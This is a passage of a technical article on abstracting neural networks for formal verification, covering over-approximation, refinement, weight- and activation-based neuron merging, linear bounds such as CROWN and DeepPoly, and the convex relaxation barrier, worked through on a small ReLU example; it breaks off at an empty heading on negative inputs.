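# Syntactic and semantic abstraction of neural networks, and the precision of linear over-approximation

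## What it means to abstract a neural network

Abstracting a neural network means replacing a trained network with a smaller or simpler one, the abstract network, whose outputs have a known relation to the original's. The technique comes from formal verification, where researchers prove properties of a system mathematically instead of testing it on examples. They use abstraction because the computation needed to verify a network exactly can grow exponentially with the number of its neurons. A verification tool can prove properties of the abstract network with less computation, and the known relation between the two networks' outputs makes it possible to apply the result to the original.

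### Networks and verification queries

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies the values of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up together with a constant called its bias, and applies an activation function to the result. Most verification research concentrates on the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(h) = max(0, h), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If z⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector of values in layer l, W⁽ˡ⁾ the matrix of weights from layer l to the next, and b⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ the next layer's biases, then

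h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾ z⁽ˡ⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ and z⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = ReLU(h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾).

The entries of h are the pre-activations and the entries of z the activations. The output layer usually has no ReLU.

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has one input x between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and one output:

z1 = ReLU(x), z2 = ReLU(2x), z3 = ReLU(2x − 1), y = z1 + z2 − z3.

On this interval, z1 = x and z2 = 2x. The pre-activation of z3 is 2x − 1, which runs from −1 to 1 and changes sign at x = 0.5. A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation can take either sign is called unstable, and z3 is the only unstable neuron here. For x ≤ 0.5, z3 = 0, so y = 3x. For x > 0.5, y = 3x − (2x − 1) = x + 1. The output rises from 0 to 1.5 on the first half of the interval and from 1.5 to 2 on the second, so its true range is [0, 2].

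A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a property of the output. The input region is a continuous set, such as all small perturbations of one image, and the question is whether every input in it leads to an output with the property. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, applied such queries to ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved, for instance, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, write a query as ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the network, P is the condition on the input and Q is the negation of the desired property, so "unsatisfiable" means that the desired property holds. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*,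 use the same notation, but their Q is the desired property itself.

The activation functions cause all of the difficulty. A ReLU is either active, passing its pre-activation on, or inactive, returning zero. Once a solver has fixed the state of every ReLU, the remaining problem is linear, and linear programming solves it quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The three neurons above allow eight, but a solver needs to check only two on [0, 1], since z1 and z2 can stay active throughout. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The Reluplex algorithm delays choosing a ReLU's state for as long as possible and often never has to choose, but its worst-case running time is still exponential.

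Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete, a class of problems for which no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, accepted the claim but found gaps in the proof. Part of the proof involved guessing an input, passing it through the network and checking the output, but it did not show that the guessed input can have a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU and use a linear programme to find the input. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output, so restricting a network's depth does not remove the difficulty. However, a query takes only polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, which is the theoretical case for removing neurons before verifying.

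### What a proof on the abstract network establishes

Deleting z3 from the example leaves a network N̄ that computes z1 + z2, which equals 3x on the input region. Since z3 is never negative and enters the output with a minus sign, deleting it never lowers the output.

| x | z1 | z2 | z3 | original output y | output without z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
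| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Elboher and colleagues call N̄ an over-approximation of N because N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every x. Liu and colleagues require the inequality only for x that satisfy the input condition P, which is weaker but still enough for the query at hand. Either way, if N̄(x) ≤ c throughout the input region, then N(x) ≤ c there too. A method is sound when proofs about N̄ carry over to N in this way.

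A counterexample for the abstract network N̄ may not be a counterexample for the original network N. The property y ≤ 3 holds for N̄ and therefore for N. The property y ≤ 2.5 fails for N̄ at x = 0.9, where the output is 2.7, but N outputs 1.9 on the same input, so x = 0.9 is a spurious counterexample, an artefact of the abstraction. If the property were y ≤ 1.8, x = 0.9 would be a genuine counterexample, because both outputs exceed 1.8. Running N on that single input is enough to distinguish the two cases and takes almost no compute.

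Deleting z3 is sound for proving upper bounds on y but unsound for lower bounds. For example, the abstract network satisfies the property "y ≥ 2.5 whenever x is at least 0.9", with outputs from 2.7 to 3, but the original network violates it because its output never exceeds 2. Elboher and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a single output and a property of the form y ≤ c. They convert more complicated properties to that form by adding a few neurons at the end of the network. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, object that the resulting abstraction works only for that one property.

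The alternative is to let the abstract network return a set. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) state soundness for an arbitrary set of unsafe outputs. If the reduced network's output set does not intersect the unsafe set, neither does the original network's. In the example, one could replace z3 with the interval [0, 1] of values it takes. The output then lies between 3x − 1 and 3x, which gives bounds of [−1, 3] over the input region. These enclose the true range [0, 2], so they are sound as both upper and lower bounds, though not very tight. Tightness here means closeness to the true output range, not the network's accuracy on test data.

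When an over-approximation is too loose to settle a query, the usual remedy is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes as a common part of model-checking tools. In this loop, a verifier checks an abstract network. If it proves the property, the property also holds for the original network and the loop stops. If it returns a counterexample, one tests that input on the original network, and the loop also stops if the violation is genuine. If the counterexample is spurious, refinement makes the abstract network more precise, typically by restoring neurons that a heuristic selects, and the verifier runs again. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which, on the same input, the original network returns −6, the abstract network returns 6, and a partly refined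 network returns 1. In the scheme of Elboher and colleagues, all merging happens before the first query and every later step only splits neurons again, so the loop must end, at worst with the original network. In that worst case, the verifier has to run all the intermediate queries as well as the query on the original network that abstraction was supposed to avoid.

Many other techniques also shrink networks. Pruning removes weights or neurons that seem to matter little, quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, and distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. The small network may agree with the large one on nearly every test image, but as Chau and colleagues point out, verifying it doesn't help verify the large one without a formal link between the two. A pruning algorithm might delete z3 just as we did above, but the deletion counts as abstraction only because it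 comes with a proof that N(x) ≤ N̄(x). Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) note in *DeepAbstract* that one can instead deploy the smaller network in place of the original, and then a proof about the smaller network is enough.

### Alike in weights or alike in behaviour

To merge or remove neurons sensibly, a method needs a way to judge which neurons are similar. Chau and colleagues distinguish syntactic abstraction, which compares neurons by their weights and biases, from semantic abstraction, which compares them by the values they take when the network runs. For semantic abstraction, they follow Ashok and colleagues in choosing a finite set of sample inputs, called the I/O set, usually from the training data. They run the network on these inputs and record each neuron's activations as a vector. Neurons with similar vectors count as similar.

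Even among three neurons, the pair most alike under one of the two notions can be the least alike under the other. With the I/O set {0, 0.5, 1}, the vectors are (0, 0.5, 1) for z1, (0, 1, 2) for z2 and (0, 0, 1) for z3. The closest pair in behaviour is z1 and z3, at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, compared with about 1.1 for z1 and z2 and 1.4 for z2 and z3. The incoming weights and biases are (1, 0) for z1, (2, 0) for z2 and (2, −1) for z3, so z1 and z3 differ in both entries, while each of the other pairs differs in only one.

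Ashok and colleagues consider similarity of incoming weights a weak criterion because it is very local and ignores what the rest of the network does with typical data. Chau and colleagues agree that semantic abstraction follows the original network more closely on such data, but they point out that its error is harder to analyse, whereas guarantees based on weights need not be restricted to particular inputs.

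It is therefore useful to check which inputs a published guarantee covers. If the I/O set in the table had been {0, 0.25, 0.5}, z3 would be zero on all three samples. A semantic method would delete that neuron, and the resulting network would match the original on every sample. At x = 1, however, its output would be off by 1, which is half the width of the true output range. This error is consistent with the basic equivalence result of Ashok and colleagues, which guarantees only that merging two neurons with equal activations on the set X leaves the outputs on X unchanged. A verification query covers a continuum of inputs, which no finite sample can exhaust.

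Ladner and Althoff close that gap by computing bounds for each neuron that hold over the entire input region, then merging neurons with similar bounds. Over [0, 1], z3 has the bounds [0, 1]. These don't depend on a choice of samples, so z3 can't be mistaken for a dead neuron. The guarantee covers the region used to compute the bounds, and a different region generally needs a new abstract network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) builds on this construction. Its algorithm has a separate step for proving that the abstract network over-approximates the original, which takes the original network, the abstract network and the query as arguments.

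Ladner and Althoff's method is semantic in spirit even though it uses no samples, because bounds over a region are information about activation values. Semantic methods can therefore differ in how far their guarantees reach, depending on whether their information about activations comes from sample inputs or from bounds.

The guarantees of syntactic methods can also depend on the input. Elboher and colleagues state their inequality for every input, but the argument in their worked example requires the values entering the merged neurons to be non-negative. Values from an earlier ReLU layer always are, but raw inputs can be negative. Another syntactic method, based on a relation called bisimulation, merges neurons whose incoming weights and biases agree up to a small tolerance. The error bound that Chau and colleagues quote for it holds for any input but loosens as the input's norm grows.

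### Two uses of the word "linear"

Papers on abstraction use "linear" for two unrelated simplifications. One is linear bounds, which apply to a single activation function. On a given interval of pre-activations, one straight line bounds the function from below and another bounds it from above. For example, the pre-activation h of z3 lies in [−1, 1], so the lines 0 and (h + 1)/2 bound its ReLU. The neuron stays in the network, and the verifier uses the region between the lines in place of the exact ReLU.

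A linear combination replaces a removed neuron with a weighted sum of the kept neurons, which Chau and colleagues call the basis. In the example, z2 = 2·z1 for every real x, because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output. We can therefore drop z2 and raise the outgoing weight of z1 from 1 to 3, which gives y = 3·z1 − z3. The network then has two hidden neurons and exactly the same output. Merging z1 and z2 into one representative with its incoming weights unchanged would miss this reduction, since the two neurons have different weights and take different values. Real networks rarely contain such exact multiples. Without them, the weighted sum is only an approximation, and a proof that uses it needs an error bound. Linear bounds, by contrast, enclose the activation function by construction for every pre-activation in the interval.

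The two simplifications can be applied one after the other. Ashok and colleagues, for example, first merge neurons and then run DeepPoly, a verifier that uses linear bounds, on the smaller network. Each step can lose precision for a different reason. In 3·z1 − z3, removing z2 lost no precision, and z1 is never negative on the input region, so any imprecision from linear bounds must come from z3, the only unstable neuron.

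## Bounding activation functions with linear functions

To bound a network's output, a verifier starts from the input region and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. The tightness of the final range depends on how much the verifier records about the dependencies between neurons and how closely it encloses each unstable ReLU.

### Intervals and zonotopes

Interval propagation records only the smallest and largest values each neuron can take. To compute the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the largest value of each neuron with a positive weight and the smallest value of each neuron with a negative weight. In the running example, y = z1 + z2 − z3 has a lower bound of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 1 + 2 − 0 = 3, the same loose bounds as before. An output of −1 would require x = 0 for z1 and z2 but x = 1 for z3. Interval propagation doesn't exclude this case because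 it doesn't track that all three neurons depend on the same x.

Zonotopes keep some of that information. In a zonotope, every value is a centre plus fixed multiples of shared noise variables, each of which varies freely between −1 and 1. The input of the example becomes x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁. Weights and biases act on the coefficients without any loss, and so does a ReLU that stays active. For an unstable ReLU, the method encloses the graph in a strip between two parallel lines and adds a new noise variable for the position within the strip. The pre-activation of z3 is h = 2x − 1, which lies in [−1, 1], and its ReLU lies between h/2 and (h + 1)/2. In terms of x, these lines are x − 0.5 and x, so z3 = x − 0.25 + 0.25e₂. Then

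y = 3x − z3 = 2x + 0.25 − 0.25e₂ = 1.25 + e₁ − 0.25e₂,

which gives the range [0, 2.5]. The improvement over [−1, 3] comes from subtracting the x in z3 from the 3x before taking any minimum or maximum.

### Two lines for each ReLU

The two lines need not be parallel. For a ReLU whose pre-activation h lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, the following bounds hold:

s·h ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), for any s between 0 and 1.

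The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line. No other valid upper line is lower anywhere on the interval, since it must pass on or above both ends. The lower line, s·h, passes through the origin. For positive h, s·h is at most h because s is at most 1, and for negative h, s·h is at most 0 because s is not negative. A slope outside [0, 1] violates one of these two inequalities. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, ReLU is linear on the whole interval and needs no approximation.

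There is a single best upper line, but no lower line is best for every h. The line with slope 0 is exact for negative h, and the line with slope 1 is exact for positive h. A linear programme can use both lower lines together, which leaves the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle relaxation is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of one ReLU on [l, u]. Methods that use one upper and one lower line must drop one of the triangle's lower edges or replace both with a line in between.

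*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes zonotope methods as the special case in which both bounding lines have the same slope. Two closely related algorithms, CROWN and DeepPoly, allow the two slopes to differ. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly in 2019.

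CROWN also covers sigmoid and tanh, whose graphs curve upwards for negative h and downwards for positive h. If the whole interval is positive, the line through the two ends of the graph lies below it and any tangent lies above. For tanh on [0, 1], 0.76h is a valid lower bound and 0.79h + 0.07, which is close to the tangent at 0.5, is a valid upper bound. If the whole interval is negative, the tangent is the lower bound and the line through both ends is the upper bound. If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the graph and touches the curve at a point on the positive side, which the algorithm finds by binary search. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve on the negative side. If the point of contact would fall outside the interval, the algorithm uses the line through both ends instead. Zhang and colleagues estimate that these functions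 take about 20% more time than ReLU. Their timings show an increase of 16 to 25% on a CIFAR-10 network (small colour photographs in ten classes) with over 10,000 neurons, and 28 to 40% on a smaller MNIST network (handwritten digits).

### Back-substitution

Back-substitution turns linear bounds on single neurons into bounds on the network's output. According to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), DeepPoly is one of the most widely used verifiers of its type and stores two kinds of lower and upper bounds for each neuron, one numerical and the other given by linear expressions in earlier neurons. Computing an upper bound on the output then takes four steps.

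1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper expression, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower expression.
3. Collect terms, which gives a weighted sum over the layer before, and repeat until only the inputs remain.
4. Maximise the resulting linear function over the input region.

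A lower bound swaps the two expressions in the second step and minimises in the fourth.

In the example, z1 = x and z2 = 2x exactly, and z3 has a negative coefficient in y. The upper bound on y therefore uses the lower line of z3:

y ≤ 3x − s(2x − 1) = (3 − 2s)x + s.

The coefficient of x is at least 1, so the maximum is at x = 1 and equals 3 − s. The lower bound on y uses the upper line of z3, (h + 1)/2 = x, which gives y ≥ 3x − x = 2x ≥ 0.

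| Bounds used for z3 | lower bound on y | upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| interval | −1 | 3 |
| parallel lines (zonotope) | 0 | 2.5 |
| linear bounds with s = 0 | 0 | 3 |
| linear bounds with s = 1 | 0 | 2 |
| true range | 0 | 2 |

The last step has a closed formula when the input region contains every input within a distance ε of a point x₀. The maximum of a·x + b over this region is a·x₀ + b + ε‖a‖. If each pixel can change by at most ε, ‖a‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients; other distances require other norms. In the example, x₀ and ε are both 0.5, and the formula again gives 3 − s. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies the same formula to networks that encode data for transmission over noisy channels.

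The lines for a ReLU depend on l and u, so the verifier must first find the range of each pre-activation. It does this by treating every hidden neuron as an output and running back-substitution from it. Zhang and colleagues give the total amount of computation as order m²n³ for m layers of n neurons each. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) reports that back-substitution takes up most of the running time and describes it as a greedy, approximate way to solve a linear programme. Stopping the substitution early and inserting the numerical ranges of an intermediate layer saves time. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested this on eight networks with six or nine layers and found that each further step back improved the bounds by less than the one before.

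Letting the two lines have different slopes gave moderately better results. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN, which allows this, with Fast-Lin, an earlier algorithm that uses parallel lines. They measured the largest perturbation that each algorithm could prove harmless, averaged over 100 images. CROWN's averages were 19 to 21% larger on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, both with 1,024 neurons per layer, but it took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

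### Choosing the slope

CROWN chooses s separately for each neuron to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is (1 − s)u²/2 + s·l²/2. This area is linear in s, so one of the two extreme slopes minimises it, s = 1 if u is at least |l| and s = 0 otherwise.

The area is a poor guide to the output bounds, though. For z3, l = −1 and u = 1, so the area is 0.5 for every slope, while the upper bound on y ranges from 3 down to 2. CROWN's rule happens to break the tie with s = 1. If we shrink the input region to [0, 0.9], the pre-activation lies in [−1, 0.8] and the rule gives s = 0. The upper bound on y is then 2.7, although s = 1 would have given the true maximum of 1.9. Even parallel lines would have given a tighter bound, about 2.34. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes DeepPoly as more precise than zonotopes on neural networks,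 but this can only be true of typical cases, because one badly chosen slope can make DeepPoly less precise.

The best slope can also lie strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the same hidden layer feeds a second output, z3 − z1, and we want a lower bound for it over [0, 1]. The lower line of z3 gives s(2x − 1) − x, which equals −s at x = 0 and s − 1 at x = 1. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a bound of −1, while s = 0.5 gives −0.5, the true minimum. The best slope can therefore depend on the query, even when the network and input region stay the same.

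*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the slopes as variables to optimise. Its method, now usually called α-CROWN, starts with slopes from a quick rule and computes the output bound. It then differentiates the bound with respect to every slope and moves the slopes in the direction that tightens it, keeping them within [0, 1]. In the example, the upper bound 3 − s falls as s rises, so the optimiser raises s to 1, which gives a bound of 2. The method doesn't change the weights or the number of neurons. Every choice of slopes within [0, 1] gives a valid bound, so the result is sound whenever the optimiser stops.

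If the pre-activation ranges are fixed, the best slopes give the same output bound as a linear programme with the full triangle for every ReLU. Xu and colleagues point out that optimising the slopes can also give a tighter bound than this programme, because the slopes in early layers affect the ranges in later ones. Suppose a neuron w = ReLU(y − 2) follows the example network. Since y never exceeds 2, w is always zero. With s = 0, the verifier computes a range of [−2, 1] for y − 2, treats w as unstable and bounds it from above by the line y/3. A linear programme built on that range still gives y ≤ 2, but it keeps the line, so its bound is only w ≤ 2/3. With s = 1, the range of y − 2 becomes [−2, 0], so w is inactive and the bound is exactly zero. The linear programme can't adjust the range during optimisation, because that would make the problem non-linear.

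Gradient steps also run well on graphics processors, and Xu and colleagues report that computing a bound this way can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear programme. They used this method inside branch and bound, a search that splits a query into cases. On the deepest of their three CIFAR-10 networks, their verifier averaged 82 seconds per query, and 1.6% of queries exceeded the one-hour limit. An earlier verifier that chose its splits by the same basic rule but computed bounds with linear programmes averaged 2,855 seconds, and 54% of its queries timed out. The new verifier examined about four times as many cases per query, so the gain came from computing each bound faster, and partly from processing many cases at once.

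### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues investigated how closely better slopes and better ranges can approach the true output range. They studied convex relaxations, which replace a set of possible values with a larger convex set over which an optimiser can find the minimum efficiently. They considered all relaxations that bound each activation function separately, with a convex function below it and a concave function above it. For ReLU, the tightest such relaxation is the triangle, so none of these methods can give tighter bounds than a linear programme that uses the triangle for every ReLU.

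Some verifiers work with the dual problem, which assigns a penalty to violating each constraint. Any choice of penalties gives a valid lower bound, and the verifier searches for the penalties that give the highest bound. Salman and colleagues proved that these methods are subject to the same limit, even when they take the dual of the original problem and skip the relaxation. Their first theorem shows that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum, provided that the bounding functions have limited steepness on their intervals. Their second theorem shows that the dual of the original problem gives the same value as the dual of the tightest relaxation. The second theorem requires a "non-interactive" activation layer, a condition that ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over disjoint windows all meet.

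These theorems establish a common limit but not how far it is from the exact answer, which Salman and colleagues measured by experiment. They solved linear programmes for the lower and upper bound of every hidden pre-activation, and then more for the output, on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. This took more than 22 CPU-years. One measure was the robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies under some perturbation of at most ε per pixel. An attack called PGD, which follows gradients to search for harmful perturbations, gives a lower bound on this error, while a verifier gives an upper bound by counting every image that it can't prove safe. An exact solver based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), with a time limit of one hour, tightens both bounds. The following results are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

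| Training | ε | PGD attack | exact solver | triangles, solved fully | fast greedy bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| to suit linear relaxations | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

Solving the linear programmes fully lowered the upper bound by about 10 percentage points on the first two networks. The exact solver often ran out of time on these networks, so it gives only a range for the true robust error. Even if the error is at the top of that range, the triangle bound is 17 points too high on the normally trained network and 27 points too high on the adversarially trained one. On the third network, the gap is below 3 points, because its training procedure favoured weights for which this type of bound is tight. The barrier is therefore a serious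 obstacle mainly for networks that were not trained to be verifiable.

A second experiment searched for the largest perturbation that leaves an image's classification unchanged. PGD's estimate was 1.5 to 5 times the proven value on MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. This evidence is weaker, because the computation required limited the experiment to ten images per dataset and PGD can overestimate the true value. α-CROWN doesn't break the barrier either. It can give tighter bounds than a linear programme that relies on loose pre-activation ranges, but Salman and colleagues optimised every range as well.

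### Constraints on several neurons

The triangle bound is exact for the running example, so another example is needed to illustrate the barrier. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], so its output is always zero. At x = 0, however, the triangle allows each ReLU to take any value from 0 to 0.5 independently of the other, which gives a computed range of [−0.5, 0.5]. A constraint requiring the two neurons to be equal would restore the exact answer. Merging them before the analysis would also restore it, because their outgoing weights, 1 and −1, add up to zero. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore receive different bounds, and removing a redundant neuron sometimes makes linear bounds tighter as well as faster to compute.

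A less artificial example is the maximum of two inputs, max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The upper line of the ReLU is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the output bound is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Let c be the output of the ReLU. Its true value satisfies c + x₂ ≤ 1 for all inputs in this range, and adding this inequality to the relaxation gives the exact bound of 1. An inequality that all true values satisfy but some relaxed values violate is called a cutting plane.

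Existing methods find such inequalities in different places. k-ReLU (2019), which Mao and colleagues identify as the first multi-neuron relaxation, considers up to k unstable neurons of a layer together. PRIMA (2022) also groups neurons and approximates each group's joint convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all their possible values. GCP-CROWN (2022) adds general cutting planes to CROWN, which can link neurons in different layers. The max example has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU uses only the triangle there and returns 1.5. The missing inequality relates that neuron to the values feeding into it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses inequalities of this type by relaxing each ReLU as a function of all the neuron's inputs instead of their weighted sum alone. In its experiments, a fast algorithm with these inequalities proved more than the best possible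 algorithm restricted to triangles. The paper calls its relaxation single-neuron, while Mao and colleagues count a similar one as multi-neuron, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether the barrier applies.

According to Mao and colleagues, solving multi-neuron relaxations takes significantly more computation than solving single-neuron ones. The joint convex hull of k unstable neurons has to contain up to 2ᵏ combinations of states, and there are many groups to choose from. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. In practice, verifiers select some small groups and approximate their hulls.

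Unlimited computation within each layer would still not be enough. Mao and colleagues define P₁ as the most precise relaxation that handles one layer at a time. It uses the exact convex hull of all the layer's inputs and outputs together, however wide the layer is. They prove that for every input region that is a convex polytope with more than one point, and for every error T, there is a ReLU network on which the lower bound from P₁ is at least T below the true minimum. The same holds for upper bounds. A rescaled version of their construction fits the running example. As x goes from 0 to 1, the pair (z1, z3) moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) and then to (1, 1). Any convex set that contains this bent path also contains (0.5, 0.5), halfway between its ends, which no input reaches. Now let further layers compute

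g = 2|z1 − 0.5| + |z3 − 0.5|,

where each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. On the path, g is never below 0.5, but at (0.5, 0.5) it is zero. A relaxation that has already admitted that point can't exclude it in a later layer, so its lower bound is at most zero. Multiplying g by 2T widens the error to T.

One could relax several consecutive layers together. But if they make up any fixed fraction of the network's depth below one, Mao and colleagues can again construct networks with an error of at least T. They separate the two halves of their first construction with layers that only copy their inputs. This version of the result extends to sigmoid and tanh. A relaxation that spans all the layers is exact, but as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* notes, finding it is no easier than the original verification problem.

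Multi-neuron relaxations can give exact bounds for more functions than triangles can. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that no ReLU network computing the maximum of two inputs has exact triangle bounds. Mao and colleagues show that for every continuous piecewise linear function on a convex polytope, some ReLU network computes it and has exact P₁ bounds. Their general construction has no direct practical use, because it adds layers that clip the output to its true range, which must already be known. For the maximum of any number of inputs, however, applying the simple network above repeatedly is enough. They also compare how many cases a branch-and-bound search needs in the worst case before all its bounds are exact. They prove that this number is no higher for P₁ than for single-neuron relaxations, although in their discussion they describe it as strictly lower. In one example, it is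 exponentially lower than with DeepPoly.

### One input region at a time

All these methods return bounds that hold only for a single input region. The lower bound y ≥ 2x from the example relies on the range [−1, 1] for the pre-activation of z3, and it fails outside the region. At x = 1.5, the network outputs 2.5, which is less than 2x = 3. For another image or a larger perturbation, the verifier has to recompute the ranges and lines. Even for a single image, CROWN recomputes the bounds at every step of a binary search over ε to find the largest perturbation that it can prove harmless.

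Linear bounds also leave all the neurons in the network, so every run takes as much computation as the last. The computation is of order m²n³, so halving the width of every layer would cut it to about an eighth, but linear bounds don't produce a smaller network to reuse on the next query.

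## Merging neurons according to their weights

Because syntactic abstraction uses only weights and biases, one can build the abstract network before choosing an input region. In the running example, the natural pair to merge is z1 = ReLU(x) and z2 = ReLU(2x), which both add to the output. Three published constructions replace them with a single neuron ReLU(wx) that has an outgoing weight of 2. The output then changes from z1 + z2 − z3 to

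2·ReLU(wx) − z3.

The original network corresponds to w = 1.5, because z1 + z2 equals 3x for positive x and zero otherwise. Max-min merging sets w to 2, which can only raise the output. Interval neural networks keep every w from 1 to 2. Approximate bisimulation sets w to either 1 or 2 and adds a bound on the error.

### Merging so that the output can only rise

Elboher and colleagues want N̄(x) ≥ N(x), so each merge must not lower the output. In the example, a larger z1 or z2 raises y and a larger z3 lowers it. In a deeper network, a neuron can raise the output through one edge and lower it through another, so the algorithm splits neurons before merging any.

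1. Split each hidden neuron into a "pos" copy, which keeps the positive outgoing weights, and a "neg" copy, which keeps the negative ones. Both copies keep all the incoming weights, so they take the same value as the original neuron and the next layer receives the same sums.
2. Go backwards from the output layer and split each copy again. The "inc" copy keeps the edges through which a larger value raises the network's output, and the "dec" copy keeps the edges through which it lowers the output.
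3. Merge neurons of the same layer and class. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. Its incoming weights are the maximum of the old ones for inc neurons and the minimum for dec neurons.

| class | outgoing weights | lead to | merged incoming weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pos, inc | positive | inc neurons | maximum |
| neg, inc | negative | dec neurons | maximum |
| pos, dec | positive | dec neurons | minimum |
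| neg, dec | negative | inc neurons | minimum |

Each hidden neuron in the example has only one outgoing edge, so none needs splitting. Both z1 and z2 are pos and inc, while z3 is neg and dec. Merging z1 and z2 gives an incoming weight of max(1, 2) = 2 and an outgoing weight of 1 + 1 = 2. The abstract network therefore computes 2·ReLU(2x) − z3. At x = 1, it outputs 3, while the original network outputs 2.

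Merging can't lower the network's output if the values entering the merged neurons' layer are non-negative. When two neurons j and k of class pos, inc are merged into a neuron t, every incoming weight of t is at least as large as those of j and k, so its weighted sum is at least as large too. ReLU never decreases, so t's value v_t is at least v_j and at least v_k. Before the merge, a neuron in the next layer received w_j·v_j + w_k·v_k from j and k. It now receives (w_j + w_k)·v_t, which is no smaller because both outgoing weights are positive. That neuron is inc, so the network's output doesn't fall. For class neg, inc, the next neuron receives no more than before, but it is a dec neuron, so the output again doesn't fall. For the two dec classes, the minimum makes v_t no larger than v_j and v_k, and the same argument applies with the directions reversed.

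Elboher and colleagues set all biases to zero to simplify the presentation. A bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra neuron that always outputs 1, so the same maximum or minimum applies to biases.

The maximum is taken separately for each incoming weight, so the merged neuron can output a larger value than any neuron it replaces. Two neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both output 1 when both inputs are 1. The merged neuron has weights (1, 1) and outputs 2 for the same inputs.

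To limit such losses, the algorithm computes the largest difference between the corresponding incoming weights of each candidate pair and merges the pair for which this difference is smallest. In the paper's example, three neurons have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). The largest difference is 3 for the first two neurons, 2 for the last two, and 1 for the first and third, so the algorithm merges the first and third. This rule ignores the outgoing weights, although a difference between two neurons matters little if their outgoing weights are small.

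Repeated merging gives the maximum or minimum over the whole group, regardless of the order in which the algorithm merges its members. The abstract network therefore depends only on the grouping, which makes it easy to remove a neuron from a group during refinement.

#### What splitting costs

Splitting can quadruple the number of hidden neurons, from 300 to 1,200 in an ACAS Xu network. In that worst case, merging must remove three quarters of the split neurons just to return the network to its original size. Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each of the six hidden layers, or 24 in total.

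The soundness argument requires only that every edge of an inc copy raises the output and every edge of a dec copy lowers it, so it doesn't need all four classes. An inc copy can keep both its positive edges to inc neurons and its negative edges to dec neurons, since a larger value raises the output through both. Two copies per neuron would therefore suffice, which would halve the worst-case growth.

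#### Negative inputs

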